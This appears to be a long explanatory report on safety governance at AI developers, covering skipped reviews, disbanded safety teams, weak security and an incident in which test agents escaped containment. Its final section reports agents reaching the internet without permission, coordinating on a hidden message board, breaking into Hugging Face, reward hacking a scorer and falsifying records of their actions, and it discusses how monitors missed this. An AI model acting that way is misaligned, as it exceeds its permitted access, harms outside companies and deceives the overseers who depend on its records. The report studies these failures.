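Besides rushed tests, insiders have described decisions that went ahead before the people meant to review them had done so, and warnings that executives heard and rejected. Several of these accounts are sworn testimony from Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, which went to trial in spring 2026.

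### The links between a test and a release

An internal safety committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, and executives decide on the release. The board of directors oversees the executives.

The board doesn't have to approve each product. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers and leaves management to them. He said one of the board's most important duties is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, according to Piedmont Exedra. A board can do that without reading test results, as long as the chief executive doesn't misreport them.

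Approval processes can fail in different ways, which need different remedies. A step is skipped when a rule requires a review and somebody goes ahead without it. New rules do little if staff ignore the old ones, so the remedy is to make going ahead without a review impossible, or at least to penalise it. A warning is overruled when the review takes place and executives reject its result, which they may be entitled to do. Written reasons and a report to the board would help. A step is missing when no rule requires anyone to check. The company then needs a new rule, because stricter enforcement of existing rules would not add the missing check.

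The table applies this to the cases below. Some entries depend on disputed accounts.

| Case | Date | Where the chain broke | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing in India | 2022 | Safety committee | Skipped step |
| ChatGPT's launch | Nov 2022 | Notice to the board | Probably a missing step |
| Enhancements to GPT-4 | Winter 2022 | Chief executive's report to the board | Alleged false report of approval |
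| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Between executives and the safety committee | Alleged false claim that no review was needed |
| Grok's instructions | May 2025 | Review of a change | Skipped step |
| Tumbler Ridge | Jun 2025 | Executives | Overruled warning |
| Grok's instructions | Jul 2025 | Testing of a change | Probably a missing step |

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly run the Deployment Safety Board. In a document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021. A model that crosses agreed capability thresholds needs a review before its first release or its use in a product. For the review, staff document in detail how they identified, measured and managed risks. Microsoft then runs a separate safety review of the finished product.

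In 2022 Microsoft put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, for users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had cleared it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the episode in the New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the Indian news site Madhyamam, which summarised the investigation in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and the users didn't know which model they were talking to. GPT-4 wasn't released publicly until March 2023, so people in India may have been using it while testers were still looking for faults.

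Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also writes that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test. Perhaps junior staff gave the advice, or leaders knew of the plan but not that Microsoft had carried it out. If Altman didn't know the test had happened, he can't have withheld that from the board.

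Microsoft's account of testing Bing's chatbot in India changed. Fortune (2023) reported in February that Indian users appeared to have encountered the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, months before its disturbing conversation with a New York Times columnist made the front page. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". A spokesman, Frank Shaw, later denied to the New York Times that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4. Microsoft has since confirmed that they did, and there is little reason to doubt this, because it goes against the company's interests and its earlier denial. The statement about 2020 may still be true, since the company could have started with older models and switched.

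The Deployment Safety Board eventually reviewed GPT-4, but too late to protect the people who had already used it. Microsoft evidently had a working copy before the review, so its agreement with OpenAI was the only barrier to releasing the model early. Stricter wording might have made no difference. A technical lock that kept the model out of products until both companies had signed off would have been a better safeguard.

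### Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, testified about the Indian release on 7 May 2026. According to *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (Drecksler, 2026), Campbell cited the release while describing OpenAI's shift from research to products. She thought GPT-4 itself posed little danger but worried about the precedent, since OpenAI would need people to follow its safety procedures reliably once its models became more powerful.

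The Deployment Safety Board reviewed only models above its capability thresholds, which already avoided wasting effort on full reviews of fairly harmless models. GPT-4 was above the thresholds. If the companies thought the thresholds were too low, they could have raised them instead of treating the rule as flexible. Ignoring the rule for one launch made it unclear when it would apply at all.

Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that developing commercial AI products takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft, but added that the company didn't necessarily need it to achieve its mission. She also conceded that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which excerpts a Business Insider report. She had supported Altman's return after the board dismissed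 him in 2023 because she believed OpenAI might otherwise fall apart.

These concessions weaken Musk's claim to be the better guardian of AI safety, but they are irrelevant to what happened in India. If anything, they make Campbell more credible, because she made them as a witness called by Musk's lawyers.

### What Altman told the board

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, later said that he had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). Three of the specific claims concern safety approvals or a product launch, and some are better supported than others.

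The oldest claim about approvals dates from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the board that the joint committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this from an excerpt of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The claim should be easy to check because the committee's reviews leave files. These could show that Altman was wrong, but might not show whether he knew it.

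The claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is better supported. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Dupré doesn't name the model. AIWI describes what seems to be the same incident and names GPT-4 Turbo, but says that Altman gave the assurance to the board and that the lawyer denied having approved it. McCauley, whose recorded testimony the jury heard, also accused Altman of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

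Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a possible motive to damage OpenAI, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Her account is first-hand and sworn, and the lawyer's reported denial supports it. Her account doesn't establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that it had, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

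ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is less disputed. Toner has said that the directors learned of it from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence in his lawsuit. But McCauley also testified that Altman had failed to inform the board.

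There is a reasonable defence for not telling the board in advance. The model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for months, so staff may have seen the launch as a new way to use an old product. Toner herself told the court that ChatGPT's safety had not been the board's main worry. Unless OpenAI had a rule that directors must hear about launches in advance, its process lacked a step. A short list of events that the chief executive must report to the board would have filled that gap.

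### How Altman and OpenAI answered

After Altman's return, OpenAI commissioned an outside review from the law firm WilmerHale, which finished in March 2024. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

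This doesn't really answer Toner, who had already said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI's summary of the review also described a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. Even if the lawyers were right that no product was dangerous enough to require a new chief executive, Altman could still have given the directors false information about approvals. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't see what WilmerHale concluded about each incident.

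In *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios interview about his investigation with Marantz, Farrow said Altman had acknowledged some of the problems raised in the broader criticism, spoken of being a people pleaser, and said he had changed over time. These admissions concern his character more than GPT-4 Turbo or any other model. Farrow and Marantz found many smaller incidents rather than a single piece of decisive evidence against him.

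OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict doesn't decide whether Altman misled his directors.

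If the main problem was that the board depended on Altman's word, the board could ask the safety committee to send it every decision directly. McCauley went further, testifying that OpenAI's governance failures were a reason for stronger government regulation and that leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal".

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's behaviour can also change after its model has passed every review. Developers give the chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt can alter the chatbot's behaviour for all its users at once, without retraining the model. Software companies guard against this with change control, under which a second person approves each edit, somebody tests it, and a log records who made it.

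In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation and evaded the company's usual review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not edit them without approval, and monitor the chatbot around the clock. In a similar incident in February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

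xAI had a review process in May, and somebody skipped it. The promised checks were therefore a suitable remedy, though xAI could have introduced them after the February incident.

In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI traced the posts to a software update that restored old instructions for about 16 hours. According to AIWI, xAI's lawyers said in a letter that these "deprecated instructions" made Grok put engagement before safety. In its heading for the case, AIWI attributes antisemitic content to an employee's edit, but in the details it links the "rogue employee" only to the May incident. Anonymous employees called Grok's behaviour "inexcusable".

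A ban on unauthorised edits can't stop an authorised update that has a bad effect. To catch one, xAI needed to test the complete prompt, with old and new instructions together, before the update went live. Either it had no such test or the test missed an obvious problem. The fixes announced in May dealt mainly with who could change the prompt, so they left this gap open.

AIWI records that, in response to a fault in a few lines of text, Turkey blocked Grok, the European Union summoned xAI, members of Congress from both parties made inquiries, and the General Services Administration, which buys services for the US government, cancelled a contract.

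### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system picked up descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some saw a risk of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

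OpenAI confirmed the ban and said it had considered going to the police but concluded that the conversations did not meet its threshold. At the time, that threshold was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company contacted the police after the attack. The main facts are not in dispute, but the public can't judge how clear the warning was because it hasn't seen the conversations or the internal messages.

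Nobody seems to have skipped a step here. The monitoring worked, employees read what it found, and leaders knew about the employees' concerns. Following the procedure more closely would have led to the same decision.

A hypothetical example shows why a company might set a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose that monitoring flags 10,000 users for violent content, and 10 of them will attack somebody. Reviewers correctly identify 9 of the 10 but wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 500 people. The police would receive about 509 reports, fewer than 2 per cent of them about a real attacker. The rest would concern people who had, for example, written fiction or lost their temper. Requiring signs of an imminent attack would prevent most of these false alarms, but attackers who never mention a date would also go unreported.

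After the attack, OpenAI changed its criteria for referring cases to the police. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, it said it could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of the violence. It also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact. It said it would get better at detecting banned users who return, because it had found that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI said it would have reported the first account under the new criteria.

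The new criteria fix the rule the leaders applied, but somebody still has to judge each case. If OpenAI recorded every warning its leaders rejected and why they rejected it, it could later check how often the reviewers had been right, which it can't learn from one terrible case.

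## Safety teams without the staff, computing power or authority they needed

Finding safety problems takes staff and computing power, and insiders have said that safety teams at OpenAI and xAI were short of one or the other. OpenAI has also dissolved several teams whose work touched on safety, though it says the work continues elsewhere in the company.

### What a safety team depends on

A safety team needs enough people and computing power, and the authority to delay a launch. When people leave, the team will probably drop work without a deadline first, such as looking for dangers that no existing test covers, and keep running routine tests the longest because releases depend on them. A very small team also struggles to check its own work, since the person who ran a test may be the only one who understands it.

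Safety teams need computing power because much safety research consists of experiments on models. For example, researchers can train a model to deceive and see whether a test detects the deception. If they can't get enough chips, they have to use a small model, and the result may not hold for a large one.

A safety team without authority can do its work well and still not change what the company does. It may also run short of staff and computing power, because teams inside a company compete for both and someone has to argue for the safety team's share.

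### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. The team would check its methods partly by training misaligned models on purpose.

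OpenAI promised its alignment initiative "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

OpenAI's promise left unclear how much computing power the team should have received by May 2024, when the company disbanded it. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. If the team was due 20 units every year, it should have received about 17 by the time it was disbanded. If it was due 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, it should have received about 4. If OpenAI planned to provide 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, it should have received less than 1. The promise also covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured. If the company went on to use 500 units over the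 four years, a total of 20 units would be 4 per cent of that.

One person familiar with the team said that nobody ever explained to the team which reading was right (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

### What the team received

About half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. It got a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

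Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman that month and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure computing power for it. One source said instead that the team had been short of computing power from the start. The team still published a paper that December on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

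Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left. He wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

Leike had run the team and spoke on the record, and several people backed him up, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the team was short of computing power. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. The sources' account rules out 20 per cent a year, but not 5 per cent a year over four years. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem, not to the team alone, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still publish how much it has used. But if it had planned to provide most of the computing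 power in the fourth year, it is odd that it disbanded the team in the first.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. They wanted to put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. This is a defensible choice, but it doesn't fulfil the purpose of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had announced as an addition to its work on the safety of current models.

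OpenAI has continued some research of the kind Superalignment did before the team was disbanded. Its 2025 study with Apollo Research, for example, examined models that withhold or distort information. The study does not show how much of the team's planned work was done.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on the subject, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI moved his team's work into other departments. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, according to Obsolete. He left partly because of restrictions on what he could publish. Rosie Campbell, who later testified about GPT-4's early release in India, left the same year.

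Brundage's assessment covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was worse prepared than its rivals. Closing a team that studied readiness leaves a company with fewer people whose job is to warn that it isn't ready, though the closure doesn't by itself make the company less ready.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a weaker example. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Data Phoenix, the members explained that mission to staff and the public and also checked that the company's operations were consistent with it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had transferred all seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

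Most of Mission Alignment's known work was communication, so it was less like Superalignment than AIWI suggests by calling it the second dedicated safety team that OpenAI had dissolved in under two years. If nobody took over the team's checking, OpenAI lost a safeguard, but no source describes a decision that the team stopped or changed.

### Who leads the work on catastrophic risk

The Preparedness team had a more direct role in launches because it assessed whether models could help cause a catastrophe. Its leadership has changed repeatedly, as Obsolete and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describe.

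| Period | Who led the work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Until July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| From spring 2025 | Several teams, with governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal | OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic |
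| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself |
| From the end of July 2026 | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement | They report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety |

OpenAI did not announce Mądry's removal or Candela's departure from the role. Candela said he wanted to write code again after years in management. A spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the safety framework. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group changes every year by design, to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Each new leader has to learn why earlier ones set a threshold where they did and build the influence to defend it, even though these changes do not look like a purge.

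A former senior employee was more worried about Mądry's removal, and told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The board's safety committee also lost experience. Besides Altman, five OpenAI employees joined it when the company formed it in May 2024, and by April 2025 only two of them still had the same or similar jobs.

Another former employee described safety procedures as "very siloed". Even while working at OpenAI, this person could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept its promises or who was responsible for them. This is one person's experience. A large company has good reasons to restrict some details, such as its methods for testing biological risks, but no such reason to keep staff from knowing who is responsible for a public commitment. Staff who don't know this can't notice when nobody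 is responsible.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026. OpenAI planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). That executive could settle disputes quickly, but would also have to weigh the research schedule against the safety team's objections. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and Achiam also left.

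These departures may have had little to do with safety. TNW cites a count of 12 executives who left OpenAI in 2026, including the heads of revenue and operations. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that some employees saw the constant reshuffles as a sign of instability.

### Two or three people at xAI

Former xAI staff complained that hardly anyone there worked on safety. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that the company's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok.

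The comparison is slightly unfair because xAI was a younger company and X had its own safety teams. A smaller company needs fewer people for some tasks, such as handling complaints, but a powerful model needs much the same tests for dangerous abilities whatever its developer's size.

A few senior leaders shared the other main responsibilities for preventing widespread harm. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, shortly before the flood of sexualised images. The timing doesn't show that they would have prevented it. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led both research and safety, also left xAI in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

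Musk described some of the departures as part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". But The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee as saying that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. If that is right, recruiting more safety staff, as xAI began doing after the scandal, won't be enough, because even a team of 30 can't delay a launch if the owner thinks its objections are illegitimate.

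### Whether closing a team makes a company less safe

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides describe nearly the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each handle one kind of risk, and disagree largely about whether that still counts as a team.

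TNW makes a reasonable case for the arrangement, arguing that warnings can pile up unread in a central team far from the engineers, and that specialists who work beside the engineers can raise a problem sooner. But someone who works only on biological risk may miss a danger that also involves hacking, and specialists inside a product team may find it harder to oppose their colleagues' launch. OpenAI says the leaders all report to Jain, which partly addresses these concerns if she sees all the results and can stop a release.

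The history of these teams is another reason not to treat keeping a safety team as proof that safety work is healthy, or closing one as proof that it has stopped. The Preparedness team existed in May 2024 but still had to squeeze its tests of GPT-4o into a week. Superalignment had a public pledge and a co-founder in charge, yet its members couldn't get enough chips.

Records of how staff spend their time would be better evidence. If OpenAI moved 25 safety researchers to other teams and each now spent half the week on safety, it would have the equivalent of 12.5 full-time safety researchers, though all 25 could truthfully say they worked on safety. The public knows how many people were on Superalignment and Mission Alignment, but not what most of them did afterwards.

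Computing budgets would help too, if they gave both the amount of computing power that safety research receives and its share of the total. Suppose a company triples its computing power while safety research falls from 10 to 5 per cent of the total. Safety researchers would have 50 per cent more than before, but the rest of the company would have more than three times as much, so the models could advance faster than the experiments meant to make them safe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. To be useful here, such figures would have to list safety research separately.

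Delayed launches are the most visible evidence of a safety team's authority, and they give OpenAI a good answer to its critics. After the July reorganisation, it paused some of its training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Jain explained publicly why that model had fallen short. Somebody at OpenAI could clearly still stop a release. But the company was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so these decisions don't show how much influence the safety staff would have in a quieter year. A count of delays also leaves out requests that were refused, so it would be more useful to know how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one.

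### Staff moved to safety work in 2026

There seem to be no comparable public headcounts or staff accounts for the safety teams at Google DeepMind and Meta. The main figures for Anthropic come from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and suggest more safety work.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Most of the first group came from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running the models, so the transfers took people away from building more capable systems.

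*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news, and that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from former close allies in AI safety. Anthropic therefore had reasons to publicise the delay, though it wouldn't have needed to transfer senior engineers just for publicity.

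This is stronger evidence than the 2023 Superalignment pledge because part of the transfer had already happened when Amodei announced it. But he didn't say how many people had worked on safety before or how long the transfers would last. Many of the new jobs may also be in security, which protects a model from theft but doesn't improve its behaviour. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and they could check in a year how many of the 100 are still doing the work.

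## Weak security and containment, and the Hugging Face breach

Some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The first warnings to attract much public attention were that thieves might get into the company and steal a model. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and broke into another company.

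### Who could have stolen GPT-4

A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors, and can train it further to stop it from refusing to help with an attack. The developer cannot recall the copy.

William Saunders, the former OpenAI research engineer who had complained of rushed safety work, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said that during his three years at the company there were "long periods of time" when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

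The number of engineers matters even if all are honest, because a thief needs to trick or bribe only one. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting a thief in. With 10 engineers, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99^10). With 300 engineers, it is about 95 per cent.

Saunders described access he had himself, so he is a good witness to the weakness. He didn't claim that anyone had taken a model, and he gave no dates or details that would let outsiders check whether OpenAI has since fixed it.

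Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, had already raised a similar concern in a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. He sent the memo to some of the directors after a security incident. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had named the memo as a major reason. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. It said it had dismissed him for leaking information. According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment.

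Both sides accept that he raised the concerns but dispute why he lost his job. The dismissal doesn't show whether the memo was right. Judging that would require the memo itself and a record of how the directors responded to it.

Preventing theft and containing models require many of the same precautions. The company has to limit what each person or program can access and notice when one of them exceeds those limits.

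### How the breach unfolded

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack software by giving them practice targets. It switches off some safeguards for these tests, because a model's refusals would hide most of what it could do if somebody removed them. The tests therefore rely heavily on containment.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the trouble began in ordinary training. On 8 May, the company gave an agent, a model that works through a task step by step with software tools, a spreadsheet task that depended on internet files it wasn't allowed to reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet anyway and failed. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board,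 although the agents were supposed to work in isolation.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team saw some of the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal service during a hacking test | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
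| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet detected the intrusion |
| 13–19 July | Gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI | Received an alert on 19 July, investigated and began stopping the tests |

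At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI says none of this affected its own customers' data. However, The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents obtained keys and credentials that exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet.

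Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, and announced the attack on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

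### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour. They worked at the company for six days without pay and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 8 July OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The other agents took no part, but most of them may never have seen the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board after the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

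The agents influenced one another, so these hundreds of decisions were not independent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that recognised that attacking a real company was outside its task and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

Many of the agents had an exercise they couldn't solve. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that came up on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

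Within four hours, agents had found a way to get the answers without doing the exercises, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. But they had read a public description of ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer, so they spent much of their joint effort trying to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so agents that already had the right one gained nothing from the days they kept working.

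The right fix depends on what the agents were looking for. If they had been searching only for answers, OpenAI could have stopped this kind of attack by making the answers impossible to find. But an agent trying to work out how it will be scored has reason to search any system that might contain a clue. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers, calling attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

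Much of the evidence for either motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, which can be a poor guide to behaviour, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. The investigators also used AI models to read the transcripts, and Wijk told reporters that these models were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. But the agents' actions also fit the explanation. Some sacrificed their own exercises so that others could learn how the scorer behaved, which would make little sense if each agent only wanted its own answer.

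Agents had also falsified parts of the record of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The examples were small tests that a reader could easily notice, and the agents' reasoning suggests the tests were meant for the automated scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to the week from 7 to 13 July. The company excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into its own systems, and the question of how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also redact information that was not public, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did during the attack, but the public depends largely on OpenAI for what staff saw in May and June. OpenAI's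 account is believable where it damages the company, but it includes little about who made each decision or why.

### One event, three kinds of concern

OpenAI traces some of the agents' misbehaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common as training went on. Cheating sometimes earned a reward, so this was reward hacking on a larger scale than usual.

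Process gaps allowed the misbehaviour to continue until it became an attack. A team saw the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the compromised service in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a security fault and fixed the weaknesses they could see. The agents that had learned to communicate in May still tended to do so when the tests restarted.

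The on-call staff's advice on 27 June is harder to defend, because the responders had already linked the alert to agents using a message board. The staff may have thought strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test. Stopping the run would have caused little disruption compared with what followed, though they couldn't have known that.

OpenAI also had monitors that read chains of thought. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight while investigating the incident.

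The usual protections for customers were also missing. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software can reduce a model's tendency to compromise the infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. Even that might not be enough in a test with tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent started the July message board. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would otherwise try to compromise the infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10.

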